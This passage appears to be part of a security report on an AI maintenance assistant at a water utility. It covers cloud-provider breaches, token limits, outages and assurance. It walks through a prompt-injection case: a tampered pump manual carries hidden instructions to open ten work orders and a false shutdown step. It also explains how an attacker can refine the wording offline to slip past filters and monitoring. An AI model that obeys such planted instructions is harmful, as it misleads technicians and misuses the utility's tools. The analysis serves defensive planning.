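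Blocking every route by which data can leave takes some care, as Microsoft's approved list showed. The assistant should display answers as plain text, without loading images, and its server should be able to connect only to the model provider and the utility's own systems. Data can also leave in work orders sent to contractors and in automatic emails about those orders. The utility can also remove private data, most obviously by leaving the network diagrams out of the index.

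### A supplier's manual with two changes

Suppose an attacker breaks into a pump manufacturer's website and alters the new manual for pump 7. He adds hidden instructions to create ten work orders and changes one step in the shutdown sequence. The utility downloads the manual and indexes it.

The attacker can rent the same hosted model, build a similar assistant and revise his text there until it works, without practising on the utility. David C advises operators to watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine his attack, but here the failures would all be on the attacker's own computer. The 99 per cent filter scans the manual once, after he has already chosen wording that passes similar filters.

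Once the manual is in the index, its hidden text could mislead the model every time it is retrieved. If technicians ask 500 questions a year that retrieve the text, and the model follows it once in 1,000 times, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent, assuming independence. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the text stays the same while the questions and the model's output vary.

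| Defence | Request for ten work orders | False shutdown step |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, warning and trained model | Usually fails | No effect |
| Separation, as in CaMeL | Fails, because the plan contains at most one order | Still reaches the technician, but with a label showing its source |
| No work-order tool while supplier text is in the prompt | Fails | No effect |

The false step is the more dangerous change, and none of the defences removes it, because it does not instruct the model to do anything. A model that ignores every hidden command can still repeat the error in an accurate summary of the manual. CaMeL's labels would let the utility block the display of a shutdown sequence from any file that an engineer has not approved. A simpler application could do the same by recording the source of each passage and sending the technician to the controlled manual. But if an engineer approved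 the altered manual without noticing the change, the controlled manual would contain the false step too.

### What would settle the dispute

An independent team could build three versions of a maintenance assistant on the same current model. The first would have ordinary permissions and the provider's own defences, the second would separate planning from reading, and the third would lose access to its tool whenever it read outside text. Skilled attackers would get full descriptions of all three and several months to attack them. The team would count the scenarios in which any attempt caused a harmful action and measure how much maintenance work each version completed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that attackers could break fewer than one scenario in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 representative scenarios without a successful attack. It would have to repeat the test whenever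 the provider changed the model.

If the ordinary version resisted the hidden instructions, existing controls would be enough for this threat, and operators would have a better case for letting agents act. If only the separated version resisted them, and it did nearly as much work, a specification should require separation. If separation reduced the work done by too much, removing the tool would be better, and agents that read outside text should not act on their own.

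The evidence so far favours removing the tool for most tasks. The best models still fail against persistent attackers in some settings, and CaMeL with its policies fails to complete more than half of ordinary tasks in several tests. But separation is already worth trying for narrow jobs that a model can plan in advance, such as opening a single work order.

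## Does an outside cloud provider make the operator more or less secure?

An attacker who breaks into the provider's computers does not need hidden instructions to steal data, because every prompt arrives there as readable text. Even if the water utility built its assistant perfectly, the attacker could steal the six passages in each prompt, and also the whole index, because one provider supplies both the model and the cloud platform. The utility could avoid this risk by running everything itself, but then staff who mostly know about water would have to keep an AI server secure.

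### What a large provider adds

A large provider can fix a flaw once for all its customers, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. In early 2021, by contrast, attackers used flaws in Exchange to break into many thousands of mail servers that organisations ran themselves. Those flaws did not affect Microsoft's hosted version.

Large companies can also afford specialists. When Microsoft discovered in 2023 that an intruder was forging its authentication tokens, it drew up 46 possible explanations and assigned a team to each, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). A utility with two or three security staff could not do that. Google paid outsiders about $3.6 million over a year for finding flaws in its cloud, according to the Atlantic Council.

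But the utility still has to secure its own application and settings. Suppose these give attackers a 4 per cent chance of success each year, and a server that the utility runs itself adds an independent 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.96 × 0.95, or 8.8 per cent. If a provider cuts the server risk to 1 per cent, the total falls to 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or 5.0 per cent. Cutting the server risk by four-fifths therefore cuts the utility's total risk by less than half.

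An example with invented percentages shows why a government might judge differently from a utility. If 100 utilities run their own servers, each with a 5 per cent chance of a break-in each year, intruders break into about five in an average year, at different times. If all 100 use one provider, the average falls to one, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an intruder will reach all 100 at once.

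### One key to every mailbox

The 2023 compromise of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, is the best-documented case of this kind. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board links the group to the Chinese government.

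When someone signs in to a cloud service, the service issues an electronic pass and signs it with a secret key. Other parts of the service check the signature and let the holder in. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, so the group could sign its own passes. Because of a flaw, Microsoft's business email service, Exchange Online, also accepted passes signed with the consumer key. The group could therefore open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

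Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was then replacing such keys by hand, but stopped that year after a large outage, before it had an automatic method. State Department staff noticed the intrusion first, using a rule they had written for a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft lacked the records to work out how or when the group got the key, and it left a mistaken explanation on its website for more than six months.

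The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that other large providers had controls Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, records many of the passes it issues, so it can reject one it never issued. Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys, which limits what a stolen key can open. The board learned this in meetings with Microsoft's competitors, so the comparison relies largely on the competitors' descriptions of their own controls.

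This shows that large providers differ in ways a customer can hardly see, though it does not mean that a utility's own server is safer than Microsoft's. A utility choosing between providers in 2022 had no obvious way to learn that Microsoft had stopped replacing its keys.

Robert Joyce, a member of the board, wrote shortly after its review that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security, and he pointed to the company's Secure Future Initiative (Joyce (2024), *Cyber Safety Review Board*). But the board noted that a different state-backed group had got into Microsoft's corporate email and some of its source code. Microsoft disclosed that breach only months after the Exchange intrusion.

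### Stolen keys, old permissions and shared hardware

Attackers without a master key can often exploit a customer's mistake. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people, accusing them of using stolen customer keys to access its Azure OpenAI service. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft had found the misuse that July and traced the keys to public websites where customers had exposed them. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025) reports that Microsoft publicly named four people in February 2025. Microsoft's amended complaint alleges that one of them also had software built to use what appear to be stolen Google keys, so the problem was not confined to one provider.

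Unit 42, the research arm of security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that stolen access is easy to sell because AI processing power is scarce, and that services which expand without limit can quickly run up huge bills. The utility can cap spending and have the provider accept the assistant's key only from the utility's own network addresses.

Old permissions caused a larger loss in October 2026. Attackers took over two accounts belonging to Qubole, a data-processing company whose customers had given it access to their Amazon storage. Some customers had stopped using Qubole but never withdrew its access. The attackers downloaded the files those permissions covered, taking data from dozens of companies, according to Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii*, which reports findings by the security company Wiz. Amazon's service worked as the customers had configured it.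 A utility could prevent this by listing every outside account that can read its storage and removing access for any that nobody has used for 90 days.

The provider, however, is responsible for keeping tenants isolated from one another. Providers often run customers' programs in containers, which keep programs apart but share the machine's operating system. In 2025 Wiz found a flaw in NVIDIA software that connects containers to AI chips. A malicious customer of a shared AI service could have used it to take over the machine, then steal or alter every other customer's data and models on it. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that Wiz researchers had earlier reached sensitive customer data at the hosting services Replicate and DigitalOcean through similar flaws.

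CISA listed no known exploitation in the flaw's CVE record, but it made that assessment in July 2025, only three days after NVIDIA announced the flaw. The danger was greatest where customers upload their own containers. Customers of the utility provider's model service can send only text, so the utility should ask whether the model shares machines with other customers who run their own code. Wiz recommends that providers separate customers with a stronger barrier than containers, such as virtual machines, which each have their own operating system.

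### Two million prompts with planted secrets

An intruder in the provider's systems can also copy prompts without accessing any customer's account. From July to November 2026, HD Moore's team at Dragos, an industrial security company, tested for this by sending nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports provider breaches, prompt theft and ignored privacy settings.

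The team planted secrets in the prompts, such as web addresses that nobody else knew and working keys to empty Amazon accounts. It sent each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. If anyone used a secret, the team could tell which provider's traffic had leaked.

Attackers used secrets stolen from three hosting companies, none of which knew about the theft until Dragos told them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the largest theft, in which attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. They tried some of the keys within hours. The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Moore thinks the attackers copied them at the point of entry.

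If the utility's technicians asked 20 questions during such a period, the attackers would get at most 120 passages. That is a tiny part of the archive, but one old inspection report could contain the password to a pump controller. The utility should remove passwords from files before indexing them. Software can recognise many standard keys, but it will probably miss a sentence describing how to reach the control network.

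Several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging, without a break-in, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Between July and October, systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened web addresses that had been planted in requests to its models. They did so for more than half of the requests, and for about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts. Prompts sent through some US hosts that resold the laboratory's models had the same result. An automatic program may have opened the addresses, but only because the prompts had reached it.

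The test probably missed some thefts, because a thief who read a prompt and ignored the planted secret would leave no trace. The utility also cannot use the test to learn which provider to avoid. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, dropped three of them after the findings, but neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the three, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. OpenRouter replied that nobody had breached its own systems. It withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, and is adopting Moore's method to check where requests go.

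Hosting companies have their own suppliers. Fireworks AI, which offers AI systems to more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted its development machines and used that access to reach customer data. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the breaches also affected some customers of Notion, a workspace company that used Fireworks as an AI supplier. Fireworks hired outside investigators and notified the affected customers.

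A breach at the provider ranked fifth among the threats to the assistant, because major providers are hard to break into. It should rank higher if the utility buys from a small host or a reseller. Moore advises organisations to run models themselves where possible and otherwise to deal directly with a major provider.

### Flaws without a public number

Customers could choose providers more sensibly if they knew each one's past flaws. For ordinary software, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system gives each publicly reported flaw a number, which customers use to find and install the right patch. The Atlantic Council argues that this system does not fit the cloud. Providers fix many cloud flaws themselves, so customers have nothing to install and the flaws may never get numbers.

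Without a number, CISA cannot add the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. There is also no system for checking whether a flaw found in one cloud exists in another, although different clouds often depend on the same open-source code. The council argues that providers are not publicly accountable because they largely decide what to disclose, and it wants governments to require more openness. It also says that newer, AI-focused clouds may lack the mature security operations of older ones, which is consistent with what happened to the hosts in Moore's test.

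Providers have responded with voluntary measures. Google and Microsoft pay for reports of flaws, and in 2024 they announced that they would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in their clouds. EchoLeak received one, although customers had nothing to install. But assessors can disagree about which flaws are critical, which usually means a score of 9.0 or above. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a critical score, while the US database scored it lower than 9.0. The Cyber Safety Review Board had asked providers to publish all cloud flaws, whatever their severity.

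Providers would still be hard to compare under full disclosure, because the one that looked hardest for flaws might have the longest list. Disclosure would be more useful after an incident, when the utility needs to know which weeks of its own logs to search. The utility would also need to have those logs, and the board that investigated Microsoft's key recommended that providers supply them at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. That board can't examine the newer breaches at AI hosts because the US government dissolved it in early 2025.

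### Foreign orders and engineering data

In their guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners warn that companies based abroad are subject to their own governments' control and laws, and may have to follow directions that go against their customers' interests. The agencies advise an operator to find out how suppliers use its data, especially through remote or offshore access, and to set rules on where suppliers may store the data and how they must encrypt it.

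Keeping data in Australia does not remove this risk. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require an American company to produce data it controls, even if the data is in Sydney. Large providers commonly say that they contest orders they consider improper and publish how many they receive.

An American order to hand over a water utility's files seems less likely than theft of those files. The risk would be much greater if the provider's home government might want to disrupt Australian water supplies. Moore's results suggest that a utility could face that risk without choosing to, since prompts sent to some American hosts reached Chinese organisations.

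The agencies want operators to protect sensor readings as well as network diagrams and other engineering records. Readings lose their value sooner, but they can reveal what a plant is doing, and a model trained on them may retain traces of them for much longer. The utility's contract should therefore forbid the provider from training models on the utility's prompts.

### What each alternative protects against

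| Option | Main protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Regional hosting | Keeps stored data in a chosen country | A foreign parent company receives an order, or an intruder breaks in |
| Customer-held keys | Protects stolen disks and backups, and lets the utility cut off access | An intruder poses as a user, or reads prompts during use |
| Confidential computing | Hides data in use from the provider's administrators | Someone tampers with the hardware, or the protected program leaks data |
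| Government-only cloud | Excludes commercial customers and restricts who may run the service | Software flaws and stolen logins |
| Open-weight model on the utility's machines | Removes the model provider | The utility configures or patches its own server badly |

With customer-held encryption keys, the utility stores the keys on a device it controls, and the provider has to request them to open files. This would have done little against Storm-0558, because the forged passes made the group look like ordinary users, so the email system would have decrypted messages for them. The hosted model also needs readable text, whoever holds the keys.

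Confidential computing addresses that last problem. The processor encrypts the memory that a program uses and decrypts it only inside the chip. Before sending a prompt, the utility's application obtains from the chip a signed statement identifying the software running there, and checks that the software matches an approved version. It then encrypts the prompt so that only that software can decrypt it. The prompt must stay encrypted until it reaches the protected software. If the gateway decrypts prompts first, an intruder there can copy them, as probably happened at one of the hosts in Moore's test.

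The hardware also has known physical weaknesses. In 2025, academic researchers defeated several of these designs with inexpensive devices placed between a processor and its memory. The chip makers replied that they do not claim their designs resist such physical attacks. An attacker would need physical access to the server, so confidential computing protects much better against an intruder on the network than against a dishonest technician in the data centre.

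A government-only cloud has fewer customers who might attack one another, but its software can still have flaws, and a water utility may not be allowed to use it. In November 2026, three people told Reuters that hackers had breached Cloud One, a US Air Force platform built on services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter) quotes one source as saying that the intruders used a software flaw to reach the controls for the whole platform. The sources were anonymous, the Air Force declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the hackers took any data.

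### Running the model in-house

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. If the utility ran one on its own machine, prompts would stay on its network, no provider could replace the model without warning, and tests would remain valid until the utility changed something. It would need to choose carefully, because open-weight models vary greatly in how often they follow hidden instructions.

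The utility would also take over the provider's maintenance. When developers found a serious memory flaw in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, organisations running it had to install the fix themselves or turn off its video features, according to Last Week in AI. Datadog describes attackers who found a publicly reachable cluster running Ray, a program that spreads AI work over several machines. They used keys and login secrets exposed by the cluster to steal data and get into other parts of the AI application.

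Attackers search for such servers systematically. Enterprise Security Tech reports that two internet addresses sent requests to more than 70 LLM endpoints in over 80,000 sessions during the eleven days from 28 December 2025, or about one session every twelve seconds. Many of the messages were harmless, such as "hi", apparently because the sender only wanted to learn which model would answer. FIR Risk's *INTEL-3* (2026) counts more than 91,000 sessions across this campaign and another that tried to exploit flaws. These figures count probes, so they show how quickly someone may find an exposed server but not how many servers attackers have broken into.

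The utility can avoid most of this danger by not connecting its server to the internet, so that someone scanning the internet from abroad could not reach it. The utility would still have to bring in updates by hand, and an intruder already on the office network could still attack the server.

### Where to put the manuals and the diagrams

The utility should use the hosted model for public pump manuals, under a direct contract with a large provider. A thief gains little from manuals the manufacturer publishes, and the provider will almost certainly maintain the servers better than the utility could. Regional hosting is worth having if it costs little. Users' questions need more protection than the manuals, because "Why is pump 7 running hot?" reveals to an eavesdropper which pump is failing. The application could mask site names before sending the prompt.

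The choice would change if engineers had added passwords or control settings to the manuals, or if the provider would not say which other companies handle the utility's prompts. It would also change if the utility already ran a well-maintained model server, since adding the manuals to it would cost little.

The utility should keep the network diagrams on its own machines, with no internet connection, because they will be useful to an attacker for years. Few staff need to search them, so a modest open-weight model is probably enough. If nobody at the utility can install security updates within about two weeks, it should use ordinary file search for the diagrams instead of AI.

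The utility would be justified in moving the diagrams to a hosted model if independent testers repeatedly broke into its server, even after repairs, and also confirmed that a provider's confidential computing protects prompts all the way to the model. The utility should also check where the diagrams are now. If engineers already email them to contractors or keep them in an ordinary cloud folder, a separate AI server will protect very little until those copies are gone.

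## What happens when the AI service is slow, exhausted or unavailable?

The public pump manuals are reasonably safe with a large provider, but technicians can query them through the assistant only while the provider's service is running, the utility has tokens left in its allowance and the provider still offers the model. If a storm floods three pumping stations while the assistant is not responding, the delay may harm the utility more than a leak of manuals that anyone can download.

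### Outages, limits, budgets and withdrawn models

Late on 19 October 2025, US Pacific time, Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia began to fail, and it took about fourteen and a half hours to recover. Amazon traced the failure to software that keeps the internet addresses of one of its databases up to date. One copy of the program was running slowly and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address. Amazon services that relied on the database also failed, including the one that starts new virtual machines. In the UK, customers of several banks and users of the tax authority's website lost access.

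In a failure like this, the water utility's technicians would lose the search as well as the summaries, because the same provider runs both the model and the platform that holds the index.

Rate limits cause shorter interruptions. A provider accepts only a set number of tokens a minute from each customer and rejects requests beyond that. If all 300 staff ask 20 questions a day and each question uses 6,000 tokens, the utility uses 36 million tokens a day, or an average of 75,000 a minute over an eight-hour shift. If staff ask questions at three times the usual rate on the morning after a storm, usage rises to 225,000 a minute, which would exceed a limit of 200,000. The application should then wait before it tries again, because immediate retries prolong the overload. It should wait one second, then two, then four, with some randomness so that the requests don't all return at once.

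A slow service can waste more time than one that is down, because people keep waiting for it. The grid design by Rashid and colleagues stops waiting for the AI after 200 milliseconds. A technician can wait longer, but if no answer has arrived after perhaps 15 seconds, the application should show her the six passages on their own.

Token budgets can also run out. The US Army brought back limits on token use in July 2026 after troops used up their allowances faster than expected (Hale, 2026, *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*). US federal agencies now face the same risk because they switched in October from paying a nominal flat fee for ChatGPT to buying it by the token (FedScoop, *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*).

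Finally, a model can be withdrawn. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and required a licence, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing*, an opinion piece from August, says security concerns led to the model's suspension. Fable models were back in everyday office use by December, judging from IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, but an operator that depended on Fable 5 would have needed another model in the meantime. Australian customers are especially exposed to American export rules because they can lose a model without having done anything wrong.

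A provider may also change a model without withdrawing it, and then nothing visibly fails. The utility could ask the model the same 200 questions every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. This would use 1.2 million tokens, about 3 per cent of a normal day's total.

### A loop of fifty steps

An agent can exhaust an allowance without any attacker. The model keeps no memory between requests, so at each step many agents resend everything that has happened so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the first request contains 2,000, the second 4,000, and so on. Over *n* steps the model reads

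2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)

tokens. Ten steps come to 110,000 tokens and fifty to 2.55 million, so five times the steps takes about 23 times the tokens.

TechRadar lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that rate, the input for ten steps would cost $1.10 and the input for fifty would cost $25.50. The utility's questions on an ordinary day would cost $480 in total if 500 of the 6,000 tokens in each question were output. IT Brew reports that competition has since pushed prices down, so a utility buying now would probably pay less.

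Suppose a faulty agent repeats the same failed search all evening. At ten seconds a step, it takes about half an hour to complete 190 steps and read 36.3 million tokens, slightly more than all 300 staff use in a day. The agent would hit the rate limit much sooner, because by the fiftieth step each request contains 100,000 tokens, and six of those a minute use tokens at eight times the average rate for the whole staff.

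Caching reduces the cost. The provider stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. In the fifty-step loop, only 100,000 tokens are new and 2.45 million are repeats. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for repeats, and nothing extra for storing them, the bill falls from $25.50 to $3.45. The ten-step loop falls from $1.10 to $0.29, so the longer loop still costs about 12 times as much. Caching doesn't necessarily help with the rate limit, because a provider may count repeated tokens towards it.

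Real agents are harder to predict than this one. ITPro's *Top takeaways* summarises a webinar by HPE, which sells hardware for running AI in-house, and warns that some models produce hidden reasoning tokens, which providers bill at the output rate. FinOps Foundation's *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs* notes that usage can spike within hours, so a monthly bill comes too late to serve as a warning. A hard limit on steps is more dependable. The water utility's assistant normally calls the model twice per question, so its developers could stop it after five calls without losing much.

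Shortening prompts can weaken security. Tracey Hannan-Jones, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *Tokenmaxxing crackdowns and AI cybersecurity risks*, warns that shorter prompts may lose their security instructions and that tight limits may push staff towards unapproved tools. Deleting the utility's standing instructions would save 11 per cent of the tokens in the pump 7 prompt, but it would also remove the warning against following commands in documents. The utility would do better to put the instructions first in every prompt, where the provider can cache them.

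### Who gets the last tokens?

In October 2026 the cyber security agencies of Canada, the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies sort uses of AI into three tiers:

| Tier | Uses | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Cyber defence and incident response | Reserved capacity |
| Middle | Compliance, policy analysis and other core business functions | Monitored use |
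| Bottom | Routine productivity, such as drafting emails | Slowed down when demand peaks |

The agencies concede that reserved capacity costs more, but argue that the added continuity is worth it. A scenario in OODAloop's *the ai token costs that can break cybersecurity* illustrates why they put cyber defence first. In it, a security analyst is using AI agents to trace a suspicious command on a central server when she sees a message that she has reached her monthly limit.

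The tiers need some adjustment for a water utility. Maintenance would fall into the middle tier with compliance reports, even though a question about a failing pump during a flood is more urgent than most security work. gHale (2026), in *How to Manage SI Tokens*, reports that infrastructure operators should use the guidance to identify the mission-critical functions that depend on AI, which would allow for this adjustment. The utility could give the on-call crew its own access key, with 30 per cent of the tokens per minute set aside. Giving priority by crew is safer than letting users mark their own questions as urgent, because they would soon mark most of them that way.

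### Attacks on the allowance and the budget

In a denial-of-tokens attack, someone uses up an organisation's tokens or triggers its rate limits so that legitimate users can't use the service. ExecutiveGov describes automated prompting and misuse of public-facing AI tools as common methods. A denial-of-wallet attack is meant to run up the organisation's bill, through complex queries or loops that make a model repeatedly process its own output.

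A monthly spending cap prevents a thief with the utility's access key from running up an enormous bill, but it also lets the thief shut the assistant down until the next month by spending up to the cap. That might take $15,000, if the cap is set at roughly the cost of ordinary use at Fable's price plus a margin. Separate caps for each user and each key reduce the problem, since a stolen login can then exhaust only its owner's share. The utility also needs an alert set well below the cap and somebody with authority to raise the cap at night.

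SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* recommends limiting query size and using "graceful degradation", which means keeping part of a service running under stress. For example, as the allowance runs low, the assistant could stop writing summaries and list the relevant pages instead.

The agencies also suggest sending token counts to the software that collects an organisation's security logs, because an unusual spike may be a sign of data theft. Seeing the whole archive through a login that could read all of it would take 6,667 questions and about 40 million tokens. If a thief asked them all in one day, the utility's total use would more than double, and an alarm on the total would catch it. Spread over 60 days, the questions would come to 111 a day and add less than 2 per cent, which that alarm would probably miss. But an ordinary user asks 20 questions a day,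 so an alarm on each user's count would catch the slower thief within a day or two.

Token counts can miss data theft, because a thief who copies the index directly uses no tokens, and one who wants a single network diagram needs only a question or two. They are better at revealing a stolen model key. The utility can compare the provider's count with the number of tokens its own application sent, and any large difference means someone else is using the key.

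### Is a second provider a real backup?

The agencies advise organisations to spread work across several providers and reroute it during an outage. More businesses than ever already move regularly between model providers, at least to save money, according to data from the expense management company Ramp cited by IT Brew.

The benefit of a second provider depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose each is down for 0.5 per cent of the year, or about 44 hours. If their failures are independent, both are down together for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, about 13 minutes. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, they are down together for roughly 4.6 hours. The second provider would still remove about nine-tenths of the lost time, but the remaining downtime would be about 20 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

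AI services from rival developers can fail at the same time because of a shared cause. On 18 November 2025 an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for many companies, and many users could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude for around three hours. Two model companies may also rent computers in the same cloud region or depend on the same open-source library. A utility that reaches both through one reseller adds another shared point of failure and another company that can read its prompts. The utility should ask each provider which cloud and region serve its requests, although a provider may not disclose all its suppliers.

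Switching also takes preparation. If the first provider's software also made the vectors in the index, another company's software can't search them, because each system arranges its numbers differently. Converting an archive of 400,000 passages of 500 tokens each again would require processing 200 million tokens. At a limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, that would take nearly 17 hours, longer than Amazon's outage lasted. The utility would have to build the second index in advance and update both whenever a manual changed.

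The backup model may answer differently, request tools in a different format or follow hidden instructions more readily. An attacker who knew the backup was weaker could exhaust the first model's allowance to force a switch. The utility can limit the damage by giving the backup no access to the work-order tool and having technicians open orders themselves until the first model is available again.

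This utility's best backup may be the small model it already keeps on its own machines for the network diagrams. That model shares no cloud or internet connection with the hosted one. It would probably be slower and less accurate, and might serve only the on-call crews, but ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies recommend smaller or local models for simpler tasks.

Contracts can't replace these measures, because even a full refund for a day's outage would be only about $480, which wouldn't cover the cost of a late repair. The agencies therefore advise infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks as well. For shutdown sequences, that means giving crews copies of the controlled manuals on paper or on a tablet that works offline.

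### Two days without the assistant

The water utility can test its fallback by switching the assistant off. Chris Butera, a CISA official quoted in MeriTalk's *CIA, CISA Stress Proactive Defense, Plus Response Readiness*, urges organisations to run exercises to test whether they can operate without the internet or other critical systems. An operator may also have to cut the connection deliberately. Cyber Daily's *ASD, CISA and partners release critical infrastructure security advice* (2026) describes guidance on isolating operational systems during a crisis, and those systems may well be unable to reach a cloud-hosted assistant once they are isolated.

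The utility could run the exercise in three stages:

| Stage | What changes | What the utility measures |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day | The hosted model is off, but search still works | Time to find the right page, and how long before someone reports the fault |
| One day | The whole cloud platform is off, including the index | Whether crews can open the controlled manuals, and how many jobs are late |
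| Half a day, on a test copy | The backup replaces the first model | Wrong answers to the 200 fixed questions, and planted instructions that the backup follows |

Supervisors should know the date of the drill but technicians should not, or they would print what they need the night before. Anyone who needs a shutdown sequence and can't find it within ten minutes should be able to phone an engineer, and the utility should record every such call. The utility should also call the provider's emergency number. In September 2026 several governments issued guidance on how service providers should communicate during outages, and NCSC New Zealand's *Communicating under pressure* (2026) advises providers to practise regularly too.

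Suppose technicians find the right page in 2 minutes with the assistant and 12 without it. At 60 faults a day, an outage would add ten hours of daily work, more than one full-time job. The crews could absorb that for a few days, but if the provider withdrew the model for months, the utility would have to hire someone or let routine maintenance slip. A 40-minute search for a shutdown sequence while a pump overheats would be more serious than an extra ten minutes on every other job.

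The utility should also compare staff who worked there before the assistant was introduced with those who joined later, since newer staff may never have learned to search the archive. Training is the remedy if only the newer staff struggle, but if everyone does, the archive is badly organised, and a better filing system would also help when the assistant is working.

An exercise in a quiet week will make the fallback look better than it is, so the utility should repeat it in summer, when demand for water is high and pumps fail more often. If the crews work nearly as well without the assistant, the utility has little to fear from an outage, but it should consider whether the assistant is worth $480 a day.

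## What do certificates, tests and laws establish about security?

When a customer, insurer or regulator asks whether an AI application is secure, the operator usually answers with a document. But a written continuity plan cannot prove that crews can work without the AI assistant, while a drill with the assistant switched off shows whether they can. Assurance is evidence, checked by someone, that a system meets stated security claims. Operators use the term for evidence of very different strength.

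### Mappings, audits, attacks and operating records

A mapping pairs an operator's controls with the entries in a framework, such as NIST's catalogue or the AI Controls Matrix. In an audit, an assessor examines settings, logs and a sample of accounts to confirm that the controls exist. In an adversarial test, often called red-teaming, skilled people try to break in. A record of operation covers ordinary use, including wrong answers and rejected work orders.

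| Evidence | What it can show about the assistant | What it leaves open | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | The utility has planned a control for each listed risk | Whether anyone switched the control on | A new tool or data source |
| Audit | The index refused a technician's request for network diagrams | Accounts and files outside the sample | A change in permissions |
| Adversarial test | Testers could create a false work order with a planted manual | Attacks the testers did not try | A new model, document, tool or method of attack |
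| Record of operation | How often staff reported errors | Rare events, and errors nobody noticed | A new model, or different users |

The assistant changes constantly because staff add documents, developers may add tools and the provider can replace the model. Replacing the model invalidates earlier tests of whether the model follows planted instructions, but not tests of the index's permission check.

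Audits often miss isolated mistakes. Suppose the utility has 300 accounts, one of which belongs to a former contractor and can still read the whole archive. An auditor who samples 25 accounts has about an 8 per cent chance of finding it. A program could check all 300 in seconds, so the auditor should ask for the complete list.

A good operating record can also prove less than it seems. At 6,000 questions a day, the assistant answers 1.5 million in 250 working days. If it opened no false work orders in that time, the true rate is probably below one in 500,000 questions (at 95 per cent confidence), which still allows one every 83 working days. But if the provider replaced the model 20 working days ago, the new model has answered only 120,000 of those questions. The limit then rises to one in 40,000, or about one false order every seven working days. Both figures assume that somebody would have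 noticed a false order. If nobody attacked the assistant that year, neither figure measures its resistance to attack.

Evidence about suppliers is often weaker still. Miller, chief technology officer of the security company HelmGuard, writes in the opinion article *Cyber security* that most businesses check their suppliers once a year with a questionnaire, and that this covers about one day in 365. He gives no source for "most", but a questionnaire is at best a mapping that the supplier has filled in itself.

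### Two organisations that asked CISA to attack them

In August 2026 CISA published an account of simulated attacks its red team carried out at the same time on a government organisation and a water utility. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that both had requested the test. CISA did not name either organisation.

At the government organisation, the team found a web application that still had its default password. The team used the application to send phishing emails from a trusted internal address and took over four workstations. A badly configured certificate service then let an ordinary account obtain certificates in administrators' names. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the team reached every business system it had targeted, moved into the cloud and read the security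 staff's email to see whether they had noticed. The staff had examined some genuine alerts but hadn't recognised the intrusion. They couldn't work out who owned the affected system or what it did, so they marked the activity as a false alarm.

Three employees at the water utility clicked on a malicious link, and security staff isolated their workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated attack*). The utility then gave the testers access to another machine so that the test could continue as if nobody had caught the first attempt, an approach testers call "assumed breach".

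From that machine, the team found a password in a readable file and used it to take control of the utility's office network. It also found a route to a gateway computer at the edge of the plant network. The gateway had no outgoing internet connection, so the team's software could not run there. Staff isolated the gateway too.

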